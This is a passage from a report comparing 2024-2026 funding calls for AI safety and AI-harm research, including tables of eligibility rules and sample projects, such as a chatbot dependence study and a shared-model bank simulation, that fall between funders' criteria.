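In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among advanced AI systems, ran a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm and ARIA, a British government research agency. Hammond (2026) announced it on 11 June in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the call's subject as AI agents that act for different people or firms and interact on shared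 digital systems. Applicants had until 8 August to ask for up to $1 million over one or two years.

In its research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences invites work on escalating harm, including tests of cascading failures, models of when a population of agents might abruptly change its behaviour, and ways to detect agents that accumulate resources and influence as a group. Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating nearly fit this agenda, and a follow-up with agents belonging to rival firms would fit it better. The published criteria don't require the harm to be catastrophic, but applicants had to show that a market, coordination or incentive failure kept companies from solving the problem themselves.

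However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes "agentic inequality and power concentration". *Agentic inequality* refers to disparities in who can deploy agents and how capable those agents are, for example if a landlord's agent could reliably out-negotiate a tenant's. The organisers' stated reason is that technical work on such disparities, although related to multi-agent safety, is "a distinct agenda", not that the harm is too small. The exclusion applies only to the joint call, so it doesn't show that any of the five partners would refuse the subject elsewhere.

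Even if inequality had been in scope, a rule about methods would have excluded many studies of it. The organisers excluded conceptual, philosophical or policy work with no technical element, as well as research aimed at advocating specific policies. They also excluded projects mainly meant to help people cooperate, such as AI for mediation or for democratic institutions. An economist who only wanted to measure what happens to tenants would have struggled to qualify.

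Schmidt Sciences also ran a larger call of its own on trustworthy AI, with a deadline of 17 May 2026 and grants of up to $5 million over one to three years. It too was for technical research. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) excludes policy, AI governance and "epistemic integrity", which covers methods of authenticating or watermarking content. A project to help people recognise faked videos would therefore have been ineligible. Yet watermarking is welcome under the multi-agent agenda as a way to trace an output to a particular agent. Eligibility therefore depended on the work's purpose, even though the technique could be much the same.

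Schmidt Sciences considered research on fairness, accountability and bias eligible only if it was tied to the agenda's questions. Several of those questions concern harm that builds up. One is when AI systems reinforce manipulative or approval-seeking patterns over extended interactions with users. Another is how to detect strategies whose damage appears only after many steps or long delays. The agenda also includes the gradual erosion of cooperative norms among agents, and it cites Kulveit and colleagues in a question about how to preserve human agency.

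So a researcher could study accumulating harm under this programme by examining how a model behaves. The agenda includes the question of how extended interactions "shape behavior over time" but does not specify whose behaviour, the model's or the user's. The psychologist might use that ambiguity, but would have to add a serious technical component and cut the study to three years.

### The concentration of power

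Two calls for proposals suggest that catastrophic-risk funders do not ignore intermediate harm. One was Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026. Longview, which advises large donors and makes grants, wanted to reduce the risk that AI would give a small group lasting control over everyone else's lives. It expected its initial grants to provide $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months.

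Its twelve priority areas include mass surveillance, oversight of AI in government, and political economy. Under political economy, Longview Philanthropy invited data collection and modelling on falling wages, mass unemployment and governments whose revenue no longer depends on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument about states, but Longview's concern is closer to Davidson's view that a few people would end up holding power. An economist could have proposed a study of wages without predicting a catastrophe in the usual sense, but the proposal had to explain how lost wages might make despotism more likely, so this too was a relevance rule.

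The joint call's "distinct agenda" therefore had a funder during the same weeks. But Longview Philanthropy asked applicants to focus tightly on extreme concentration, not on adjacent issues such as "existing inequalities". It told them not to fixate on mid-2026-level AI, though it accepted that such AI could already cause new problems in many fields. On autonomous weapons, it was less interested in current issues, which it said included crisis escalation.

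Ordinary agentic inequality, like the tenant's, thus had no obvious place in either call in June 2026. The partners in the joint call left it to others, and Longview Philanthropy would probably have found it not extreme enough. The gap was narrow, however, because Longview also wanted tools that inform and empower citizens, including AI delegates that faithfully represent their users. Such a delegate might have helped the tenant.

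Longview Philanthropy also preferred projects that produce useful outputs in months rather than years, though it was open to longer ones. For its pooled fund, which anyone can give to, it applies a more conventional test and generally focuses on how far a project would reduce global catastrophic risks.

The other counterexample, which is older and broader, is the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for projects lasting up to three years. The final review round began on 31 October 2024. Suggested topics included income redistribution, publicly controlled AI, new ways to find out what the public wants, and AI assistants loyal to individuals as a counterweight to corporate power. The last topic is very close to agentic inequality.

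The institute made 13 awards. Two news organisations, CalMatters and The Markup, received money to trace AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. The research institute Mila was to simulate social settings and test defences against AI-powered manipulation, particularly in pre-election discussion on social media. Another team was to build an index of how AI helps to concentrate power in every type of government, including mature democracies. These three projects concern harms that can do lasting damage without a global catastrophe, and at least the lobbying project studies conduct that is already under way.

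The Future of Life Institute asked applicants to address the concentration of power. It believed that extreme concentration would be disastrous for everyone, but it did not require applicants to show a link to extinction or collapse. It discouraged proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI capabilities or the need for advanced systems to be safe, and it was unenthusiastic about projects that merely reinforced existing checks on power. A sceptic about advanced AI who wanted to strengthen ordinary competition law might have failed on both grounds, however much harm monopolies cause.

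The Future of Life Institute has since allocated that money, and it does not accept unsolicited requests. Its *Grantmaking work* listed no open programme in October 2026. A later call, *Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges Posed by the AGI Race*, was open only to religious projects and closed on 2 February 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things people can.) The 2024 programme shows that the institute was willing to fund such work, but people with similar ideas can no longer apply to it.

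### Macroscopic and the middle powers

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, defines its work by cause. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and to improve the welfare of AI systems. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* says it can grant and invest up to $100 million a year, and also names animal welfare and the risks of fanatical ideologies as causes.

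The interest in ideologies may help some research on intermediate harms get funded. For example, the AI-driven spread of harmful ideas that Kulveit and colleagues fear starts well short of disaster and then escalates. But an interest is not an eligibility rule, and researchers can't tell from it how direct the link to fanaticism has to be.

Macroscopic also took part in the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a public call with about $10 million to allocate and a deadline of 23 October 2026. The call is for work on how countries other than the United States and China can stay relevant to AI development and help make it safe, for example as independent evaluators or as neutral parties that verify agreements. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million. The focus on these countries does little to define how severe a harm must be, but a study of chatbot users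 would need a clear connection to their role in AI.

The eight calls used these rules:

| Funder and call | Date | Kind of rule | What it excluded or discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Closed January 2026 | Relevance, restated as severity | Work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risk |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | Closed April 2025 | Method, with a list of priority subjects | Work outside 21 areas had lower priority; three areas had a high bar |
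| Coefficient Giving, global health and wellbeing | June to August 2026 | Severity, with a floor and a ceiling; path to impact | Work mainly on catastrophe; direct use of AI tools; research without a clear path to impact |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, multi-agent safety | June to August 2026 | Subject and method | Agentic inequality and power concentration; purely non-technical work |
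| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Closed May 2026 | Method, with a relevance rule for fairness research | Policy and governance; epistemic integrity; fairness research not tied to the agenda |
| Longview Philanthropy, extreme power concentration | Closed July 2026 | Relevance | Partisan proposals; a focus on existing inequalities or on AI at its mid-2026 level |
| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | Final round October 2024 | Relevance | Projects not focused on AI; proposals that dismissed its rapid progress |
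| Astralis Foundation with Macroscopic, middle powers | Closed October 2026 | Subject | Work unrelated to the role of middle powers |

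## What do funders of work on present-day AI harms accept and refuse?

Researchers whose work fits none of the catastrophic-risk calls can turn to foundations and governments that fund work on harms people already suffer. The foundations publish few exclusions. They tend to name priorities and choose many of their grantees themselves, so their recent grants are as good a guide to eligibility as their rules. Humanity AI, the MacArthur and Ford foundations and the European AI & Society Fund do not bar work on catastrophes, but they rarely mention it. They fund some research, but they fund advocacy, journalism and policy analysis more often than long studies of people.

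### Who leads the work

When the MacArthur Foundation and nine others launched Humanity AI in October 2025, they named five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The $10 million open call that Humanity AI (2026) announced on 10 September, which closed on 21 October, covered only education, the economy and culture. A study of how faked videos erode trust in elections would have fit the coalition's priorities but not this call.

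Humanity AI set no minimum or maximum severity for the harms that projects could address, so a bad grading tool in one school district and the loss of millions of jobs were both eligible subjects. It was selective about who ran the project, and wanted "community-led" work, in which the people most affected by a technology set the goals and direct what happens. Applicants also had to focus on communities in the United States and apply through a US charity.

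The exclusion of research-only projects still allows some research, since the coalition's examples of eligible work include audits of AI systems and evaluations centred on overlooked communities. A warehouse workers' union, for example, could have requested up to $1 million for a three-year audit of scheduling software, with statisticians doing the analysis.

Accumulating harm fits this rule badly, though, because people have to notice a harm before they can organise against it. Warehouse workers know that software sets their shifts, and some have unions. Adults who have drifted away from their friends over four years of talking to a chatbot may not connect the two, and probably no organisation represents them. Researchers may have to study such a harm before a community forms around it.

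The coalition's first pooled grants, made in May 2026, came to $8 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million. The large one is for AI Civics, a project on how communities can direct the use of AI, which starts with meetings in public libraries. Four of the smaller grants have research or analysis among their stated purposes:

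- *AI Now Institute*: policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government.
- *Partnership on AI*: joint research by academics, companies, campaigners and the media.
- *Distributed AI Research Institute*: connections between researchers who work with communities.
- *Council on Foreign Relations*: policy ideas and analysis on major AI questions.

Together they received $2 million, a quarter of the total. Most of the other recipients do work such as civil-liberties advocacy, support for journalists and guidance for colleges. The count is rough because Data & Society, which leads AI Civics, is a research institute and may publish what it learns. But none of the eleven stated purposes describes a study that follows people over time.

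The coalition's rules don't prohibit work on catastrophic risk, though its examples leave it out. At the launch, the foundations illustrated "security" with driverless cars and automated credit decisions. But they also acknowledged that people worry about AI and national security. The Council on Foreign Relations could spend its grant on nearly any large risk.

### MacArthur and Ford

In its own grants, the MacArthur Foundation goes further in funding both research and work on large-scale risk. In February 2026 it announced $10 million in grants to support Humanity AI's aims. AI Now received $2 million to expand its work on AI and national security, and the think tank New America received $1 million for work that includes AI and geopolitics. Another $1 million went to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, partly for research that measures AI's effects on the economy and the workforce.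 Such measurements could detect an accumulating harm if they were repeated over several years.

These grants still leaned towards policy and public discussion. The London School of Economics, for instance, received $2 million for a global forum on AI and social science, and the Brookings Institution received $2 million to help decision-makers understand AI and write better policy.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes the programme behind much of its AI work. The foundation funds organisations that design and carry out evaluations and audits of AI systems, develop policy, or help professionals in fields such as healthcare use AI responsibly. It wants oversight to consider effects on individuals, communities and society, a scope that would include most intermediate harms. It gives general support whenever it can. However, it is not accepting unsolicited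 proposals, so researchers it doesn't already know can only tell it about their ideas, even if the subject fits.

The Ford Foundation's position is harder to establish because the foundation is replacing its programmes. Its *U.S. and International Strategy*, which predates the change, is mostly about inequality and rights. The examples include discriminatory advertisements for housing and jobs, and biased algorithms that send more police into some communities. The strategy also describes technology as dividing people and amplifying disinformation, which are wider and slower harms.

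In October 2026 the Ford Foundation announced a new strategy to support the conditions that democracies need (Ford Foundation, 2026). Its seven new programmes are racial justice, gender equality, public safety, trustworthy information, inclusive economies, democratic governance and global cooperation (Pollard, 2026, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more*). None has technology in its name. Work on AI could continue under trustworthy information or inclusive economies, but Ford will only explain the programmes during 2027. It expects to make about $700 million in grants that year (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*).

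Ford's president, Heather Gerken, explained the change by telling the Associated Press that if the rule of law and elections fail, everything else the foundation cares about falls apart. The same reasoning would justify research on escalating harm. Kasirzadeh similarly argues that damage to one institution can spread to others. Until the details appear, it is unclear whether Ford will fund research on how AI contributes to such damage.

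### Europe's pooled fund

Seventeen foundations pool money in the European AI & Society Fund, which supports organisations across Europe. Its *Strategy 2026-2030* aims to reduce technology corporations' control over AI. The fund promises flexible long-term money for technology and social-justice groups, and says it will explore more targeted grants on climate, labour and "our social fabric". The last phrase could cover loneliness, distrust or dependence on machines, all of which can build up slowly.

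The strategy does not mention global catastrophe, but the European AI & Society Fund, like some catastrophic-risk funders, worries about a few people or firms gaining too much power through AI. Longview Philanthropy wanted work on extreme concentration, whereas the European fund starts from the power that companies already have. Its *News & Publications* announces fellows who will investigate market power in AI and build evidence for intervening. An economist who measures how the largest firms gain control over smaller ones might therefore interest both funders, but would have to write a different justification for each.

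The European AI & Society Fund's earlier grants paid for long-term investigations into AI harms as well as policy work, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. They also helped groups campaign for better conditions for gig workers and for AI that people with disabilities can use. The fund renewed 14 such grants for €1.8 million, an average of about €129,000 each. One recipient, Algorithm Audit, describes itself as small and growing. A grant of that size can keep a small organisation going, but it would not pay for a study of 2,000 people over four years.

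The European AI & Society Fund's other programmes pay for different kinds of work. One call offered up to €200,000 for ways to hold people responsible for harms that AI has caused in Europe. This suits incidents with an identifiable victim and culprit better than harms with thousands of small causes. *Building Narrative Power* covers data centres, jobs and young people's lives, any of which could involve intermediate harm, but its €2 million is for developing and testing ways to tell the public about them. In 2025 the fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, whose work ranged from lawsuits to practical toolkits.

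### The price of studying people

Small grants are a particular problem for studies that collect data directly from people, for example through interviews, surveys or experiments, because these cost more than tests of software. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about such studies and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents from all disciplines agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people. The obstacles they reported most often were a lack of time, funding and access to participants.

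Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers tended to value such studies less and to work less often with other disciplines. If technical researchers review the proposals, a study of people could fail to get funding even where the rules allow it. This is a guess, because the survey didn't cover review panels. It also didn't cover which funders had turned people down or why, so we can't tell from it whether the problem was a shortage of money or an unfavourable rule. The interviewees had volunteered, which probably favoured people already interested in human research.

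### The OpenAI Foundation

One private funder has put catastrophic risks and everyday harms into the same programme. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, announced its AI Resilience programme in June 2026. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, listed four initial areas:

- *Biosecurity*: preventing engineered pandemics, with a preference for defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
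- *Cybersecurity*: protecting important organisations that can't afford strong defences of their own.
- *Model safety*: keeping AI systems truthful and under human control, partly through independent institutions that test them.
- *Young people*: independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, explains this breadth by comparing AI with fire and electricity. Better materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes made cities safer from fire, and insulation, circuit breakers and independent testing made electricity safer. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, and that the foundation now considers alignment one part of a larger problem. On this view, research on how society copes with AI can be worth funding even if it has no link to extinction.

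The foundation chose the four areas because they combine large, near-term risks with a chance of immediate impact. The area on young people includes human connection and development, where harm can take years to appear. The programme therefore covers some slow harm, but only to young people, even though such harm seems not to meet the foundation's criteria. The foundation is developing its work on jobs and the economy as a separate programme. Declining trust in the news and errors in public administration have no obvious place in either programme, although Zaremba expects the resilience programme to expand.

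It is also unclear what kind of work the OpenAI Foundation wants to fund. On its website, the foundation describes AI Resilience as support for "practical technical solutions", whereas Zaremba's essay also calls for independent research and public infrastructure. The foundation's grants could clarify this, and by June it was finalising more than $130 million of them and planned to publish the details soon. But in autumn 2026, none of its ten latest headlines named the recipients, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to biosecurity and how much to young people.

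The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial interest in the results, because its wealth depends partly on OpenAI's success, and evidence that chatbots stunt teenagers' friendships could hurt the company. A funder with such an interest can still pay for honest work. For example, the foundation says recipients of its community grants can use any firm's AI tools or none. For research, the most important terms are who controls the conclusions and whether the researchers must publish them.

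OpenAI itself, a separate funder, has offered both stricter and looser terms. In its programme on teenagers, OpenAI requires researchers to send it an interim update and a final report. It encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. Reviewers consider whether a project complements OpenAI's internal research and may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. They also judge whether the project can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not.

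The preference for ChatGPT may be reasonable, since a study of a widely used product may be more useful than a study of an obscure one. The publication terms are a greater weakness, because researchers could choose not to publish an unwelcome result. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on children and AI, with better safeguards. Its announcement *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* says that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and that findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. Nothing in either set of terms shows that OpenAI has influenced a result.

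### Britain's call for work on systems

Of these programmes, the British government's systemic safety grants came closest to asking for research on intermediate harm. The institute now called AISI opened the call in October 2024, with up to £200,000 for each project and £4 million for the first round. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, it told applicants it wanted work on "both ongoing and anticipated risks" to the systems society depends on.

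The institute excluded work on AI models themselves. In the example it gave, on misinformation, helping people to trust legitimate content even when much AI output is unreliable was in scope, but training a model to make fewer factual errors was not. Coefficient Giving's technical call had nearly the opposite terms, since it dealt with models and not their users. Anyone who wanted to study both a model's flattery and its effect on users would have had to split the work between two such calls or find another funder.

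The institute also limited the time frame. It was less interested in highly advanced capabilities, such as superintelligence, that might take much longer than five years to arrive. But it was open to various assumptions about the next two to five years, so a harm did not need to have happened already.

Its examples range widely in severity, sometimes within a single sector. In emergency services, they include both the reinforcement of social biases and coordinated failures during a crisis. In finance, AI tools might set unfair prices or collude without any human intending it, and many might fail at once. One suggested project would help insurers price both continuing harms to particular communities and rare, massive catastrophes. Grouping these subjects makes sense if ordinary faults and disasters have common causes, such as many organisations relying on the same model.

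The institute's sample problem statement, about people's reliance on AI for legal and medical advice, amounts to a proposal for studying accumulating harm. The consequences for one person can be severe, but the effects on the legal and medical systems are unclear. Public bodies don't know how much people use AI for such advice, have no standard measure of how much reliance is appropriate, and lack scenarios for what happens if reliance keeps growing. Earlier research mostly tested what models can do and produced little data on how people use them.

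A grant applicant could have proposed to measure how often staff in the welfare office described earlier accept the AI system's output and how many errors they correct. The project would have met the rules on subject, method and timing without any argument about catastrophe. The rules set no minimum or maximum severity for the harm. However, £200,000 would probably not have been enough to follow many offices for long.

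### From safety to security

The institute did not repeat the systemic call in the same form. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on safeguards, control of AI systems, alignment and societal resilience. Societal resilience still allowed for some work on institutions and users. In 2025 the institute also supported the Trinity College Dublin study of AI companions.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons development and cyberattacks, and on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

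The February 2025 change removed subjects from the institute's remit but didn't require harms to be more severe. Fraud against one pensioner is a smaller harm than bias in a national benefits system, but after the change fraud was clearly within the institute's focus and bias was not. Some of the 2024 examples, such as biased transport planning, would have been harder to justify under the new remit. Work on chatbot dependence, which is neither a bias nor a speech issue, could still qualify.

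The institute's largest programme for outside researchers at that time, the Alignment Project, addressed a different problem. It launched in July 2025 with partners that included Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. It began with £15 million, more than three times the budget of the first systemic round, and offered up to £1 million per grant. The project funds work on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend, and on detecting when they don't. Economists and psychologists can apply if their methods contribute to alignment. A psychologist might get funding to study how people supervise a model, but probably not to study how years of conversation with one affect them.

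Within a year, a government institute went from refusing model-focused work in one programme to concentrating on it in another. The two programmes could complement each other if both continued. But the systemic grants have no regular successor, so researchers who study institutions lost the programme that better suited their work.

### Cancelled grants in the United States

On 18 April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder of university research, published new priorities. It said it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation or disinformation if the results could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It also restricted work that favours some groups over others. The NSF began to cancel existing awards that didn't match the new priorities.

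NSF terminated more than 400 awards in the first wave and over 1,500 within a few months. These totals cover every subject, and a large share of the awards concerned diversity or science education, so the totals are a poor measure of the loss to misinformation research and a worse measure of the loss to AI research.

The rule on misinformation concerns what the research is for, not how severe the harm is. Faked recordings that start a riot and false rumours that slowly weaken trust in elections could both fall under it. A computer scientist who studies the technical signs of a faked video might avoid the rule, while a political scientist who tests ways of stopping its spread might not. The rule affects research on intermediate harms more directly than anything in the private funders' terms. It also reached researchers whose proposals had already passed expert review, so those proposals can't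 simply have been weak.

The first court rulings differed. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore many cancelled grants to University of California researchers. In August a judge in New York refused a similar request from 16 states. The same month, the Supreme Court indicated in a case about NIH grants that claims over cancelled awards belong largely in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and has little power to reinstate a project. By the end of that summer, whether researchers got a grant back depended partly on where they worked. Even a successful lawsuit can come too late for a study of slow change, because researchers can't go back and collect several months of missed measurements.

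### A Canadian programme with both

Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024, with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The institute funds independent research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In 2025 CIFAR set up one team to protect courts from AI-generated evidence and another to reduce AI systems' bias against dialects. The institute was also a partner in Britain's Alignment Project.

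The work on courts is a good example of research on intermediate harm. One forged recording might decide one case, but if judges and juries can no longer tell what is real, they may start to doubt genuine evidence as well. CIFAR funded this work as AI safety, and did the same for work on dialect bias just as Britain was removing bias from its institute's focus. A government can therefore treat these subjects as part of safety, but two funded teams are little evidence of how much of the budget such work will receive.

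The main programmes used these rules:

| Funder and programme | Date | Kind of rule | What it excluded or discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, open call | Closed October 2026 | Subject, method and who leads | Research without community leadership and action; AI literacy and adoption; work outside the US |
| MacArthur Foundation, Technology in the Public Interest | Continuing | Subject, mostly by invitation | Unsolicited proposals |
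| Ford Foundation, new strategy | Announced October 2026 | Subject; details due in 2027 | Not yet published |
| European AI & Society Fund, narrative programme | First stage closed August 2026 | Subject and method | Work other than narrative strategies on data centres, jobs and young people |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | Announced June 2026 | Priority subjects, chosen for large near-term risks | No published exclusions; areas beyond the first four must wait |
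| OpenAI, research on teenagers | Closed October 2026 | Subject and age group | Studies of other ages; for-profit applicants had lower priority |
| AISI, systemic safety grants | Opened October 2024 | Method and time horizon | Model-focused work; capabilities more than about five years away had lower priority |
| AISI and partners, Alignment Project | Launched July 2025 | Subject | Work that doesn't contribute to alignment |
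| US National Science Foundation, revised priorities | April 2025 | Subject and purpose | Research to combat misinformation that could be used to infringe protected speech |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, research through CIFAR | Launched November 2024 | Subject, broadly defined | No exclusion by severity evident from its awards |

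## Which research projects fall between the rules?

A project that is ineligible under one funder's rules may suit another funder, so a real gap exists only where every set of rules excludes the project. Five sample projects on intermediate harm make it possible to look for such gaps:

- *Dependence study*: a psychologist surveys 500 adult chatbot users every three months for two years, to see whether they become emotionally dependent.
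- *Jobs tracker*: economists publish quarterly figures on how AI changes hours and pay in the outsourcing industries of poorer countries.
- *Bank simulation*: computer scientists build many simulated banks whose AI agents run on the same model, and test whether one fault brings down several banks.
- *Access measure*: a team measures who can use AI agents, how capable those agents are and how many each user can run.
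- *Evidence study*: over one year, researchers repeatedly show people genuine recordings and count how often they dismiss them as fake.

In the table, "eligible" means that the published terms plainly cover the project as described, and "ineligible" means that a stated term or the call's subject rules it out. "Arguable" means that reviewers could reasonably disagree. The table leaves out foundations that mostly choose their own grantees, as well as the calls on technical safety, alignment and middle powers, which none of the five projects naturally fits. It includes OpenAI's *AI and Mental Health Grant Program* (2025), which offered $5,000 to $100,000 per project.

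| Call or programme | Dependence study | Jobs tracker | Bank simulation | Access measure | Evidence study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Coefficient Giving, global health and wellbeing | Arguable | Eligible | Arguable | Arguable | Ineligible |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, multi-agent safety | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
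| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Arguable | Ineligible | Arguable | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Longview Philanthropy, extreme power concentration | Ineligible | Arguable | Ineligible | Arguable | Ineligible |
| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | Ineligible | Arguable | Ineligible | Arguable | Arguable |
| Humanity AI, open call | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
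| British systemic safety grants | Ineligible | Arguable | Eligible | Arguable | Eligible |
| OpenAI, mental health | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| OpenAI, teenagers | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| NIH, chatbot notice | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |

The marks are judgements, and another reader might change a few. The projects were chosen because each looked likely to have trouble with the eligibility rules, so they illustrate how gaps could arise but can't show how common gaps are.

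Of the 55 marks, 32 are "ineligible". The reasons are subject, method, country, participants' age and project length, never that the harm is too small. The size of the harm matters mainly in the top row, where a reviewer could admit or reject all five projects depending on how strict they are.

### Two years of chatbot use

The dependence study is eligible under both NIH's and OpenAI's terms, but neither funder offers enough money for it. NIH named dependency among its interests but set aside no funds. None of the nine example topics in OpenAI's mental health call concerned dependence, though OpenAI said successful proposals could go beyond the list.

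The budget is a bigger problem. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) paid each participant $20 for a one-year follow-up survey. At that rate, nine quarterly surveys of 500 people would cost $90,000. Even OpenAI's largest grant would leave only $10,000 for two years of staff time.

The British systemic grants were larger, but C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a Cambridge research centre, gives their length as 12 months. The psychologist also couldn't have planned to combine the two funding sources, because the British call had an initial deadline of 26 November 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. OpenAI's call opened just over a year later and closed within three weeks.

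Real studies make the same trade-off between sample size and length. Suh and colleagues saved money by surveying people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024, and 114 adults responded. Those with stronger motives of any kind for using AI reported more problematic use a year later. Emotional use accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did. But the researchers measured problematic use only once, so they can't tell whether it grew. They acknowledge no funder between their conclusion and references, where such acknowledgments usually appear.

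*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials, with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main trial, participants talked every weekday for four weeks to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendly. Those with the warmer versions felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The month of conversations did not discernibly benefit their emotional or social health.

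Five of the seven authors list AISI as an affiliation, so government salaries probably covered part of the cost. AISI's staff could adjust a model and study its users in the same project, which would have been an awkward fit for AISI's own systemic grants.

### Banks that share a model

The bank simulation fits two calls. For the British call, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* suggested simulating failures in finance. In a joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners wanted tests of cascading failures among agents. But a team that missed the British deadline had to wait more than 18 months for the joint call, which opened in June 2026.

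The research question is a good one, as Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show. They divide each AI trader's action into a part that pushes the price towards its true value and a remainder. If the traders' remainders are independent, they tend to cancel out. If the traders think alike, the remainders add up. For *N* traders whose remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average remainder is

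(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. In a test of seven models, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Ten such models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, and a thousand would barely reduce it further. Buying models from different companies might not help much, because sharing a provider made no significant difference to the models' similarity, which increased with their general capability.

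Ross and colleagues then simulated a market, in which AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. But when the researchers gave every AI trader the same misleading commentary, pricing errors in markets made up entirely of AI traders reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

This market had a single asset whose true value changed on a fixed schedule. A reviewer might reject a similar proposal as too simple, because the Cooperative AI Foundation excluded "toy systems", meaning proposals that don't test the most advanced models' agents under realistic conditions. A proposal would be more likely to qualify if it gave each bank its own agents, with tools and lasting memory, and based the links between banks on real data. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) has a measure of how far two banks use the same AI vendors, and the team could use it for those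 links. The organisers also excluded remedies that rely on one overseer controlling every bank's agents, so the proposal would need to avoid those.

The paper by Ross's team, from MIT and Harvard, also names no funder between its conclusion and its references. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) similarly show mathematically that a shared model creates a risk that adding more agents can't remove. Both work for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bank supervisors have their own reasons to study such failures and the staff to do it, so some of this research can happen without a grant.

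### Outsourced jobs

The jobs tracker is the easiest case, because Coefficient Giving listed almost the same project as an example in its health and wellbeing call. But by default, the call's grants last two years and are non-renewable, which allows eight quarterly readings and only four year-on-year comparisons, one for each quarter. Those could reveal a sudden loss of work, but a slow decline would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

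Some of the changes have happened fast enough to measure. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), about freelancers in Bangladesh, cites Demirci and colleagues' study of a leading freelancing platform. The study found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for the writing and coding work most open to automation fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) argues for measuring such effects task by task, because job titles hide them, and applies the idea to freelancers in Kenya.

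Both papers appeared in November 2026, about three months after the health and wellbeing call closed, so the call is very unlikely to have funded them. Researchers were evidently already studying the subject, but the call could add repeated measurement.

### Trust in genuine evidence

*Examples of systemic AI safety projects* lists the loss of trust in evidence as a possible subject, and some projects in the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* are close to it. One is about AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. The harm there escalates, much like the faked recording that sets off a riot. Another is about AI agents and the truthfulness of information.

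AI companies have also supported work in this area. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on synthetic content and three other subjects and awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees.

None of the 20 British project titles mentions people who stop believing genuine recordings. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how such disbelief could affect the International Criminal Court. A commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order could claim that someone had cloned his voice, and the judges might have to delay or discount authentic evidence.

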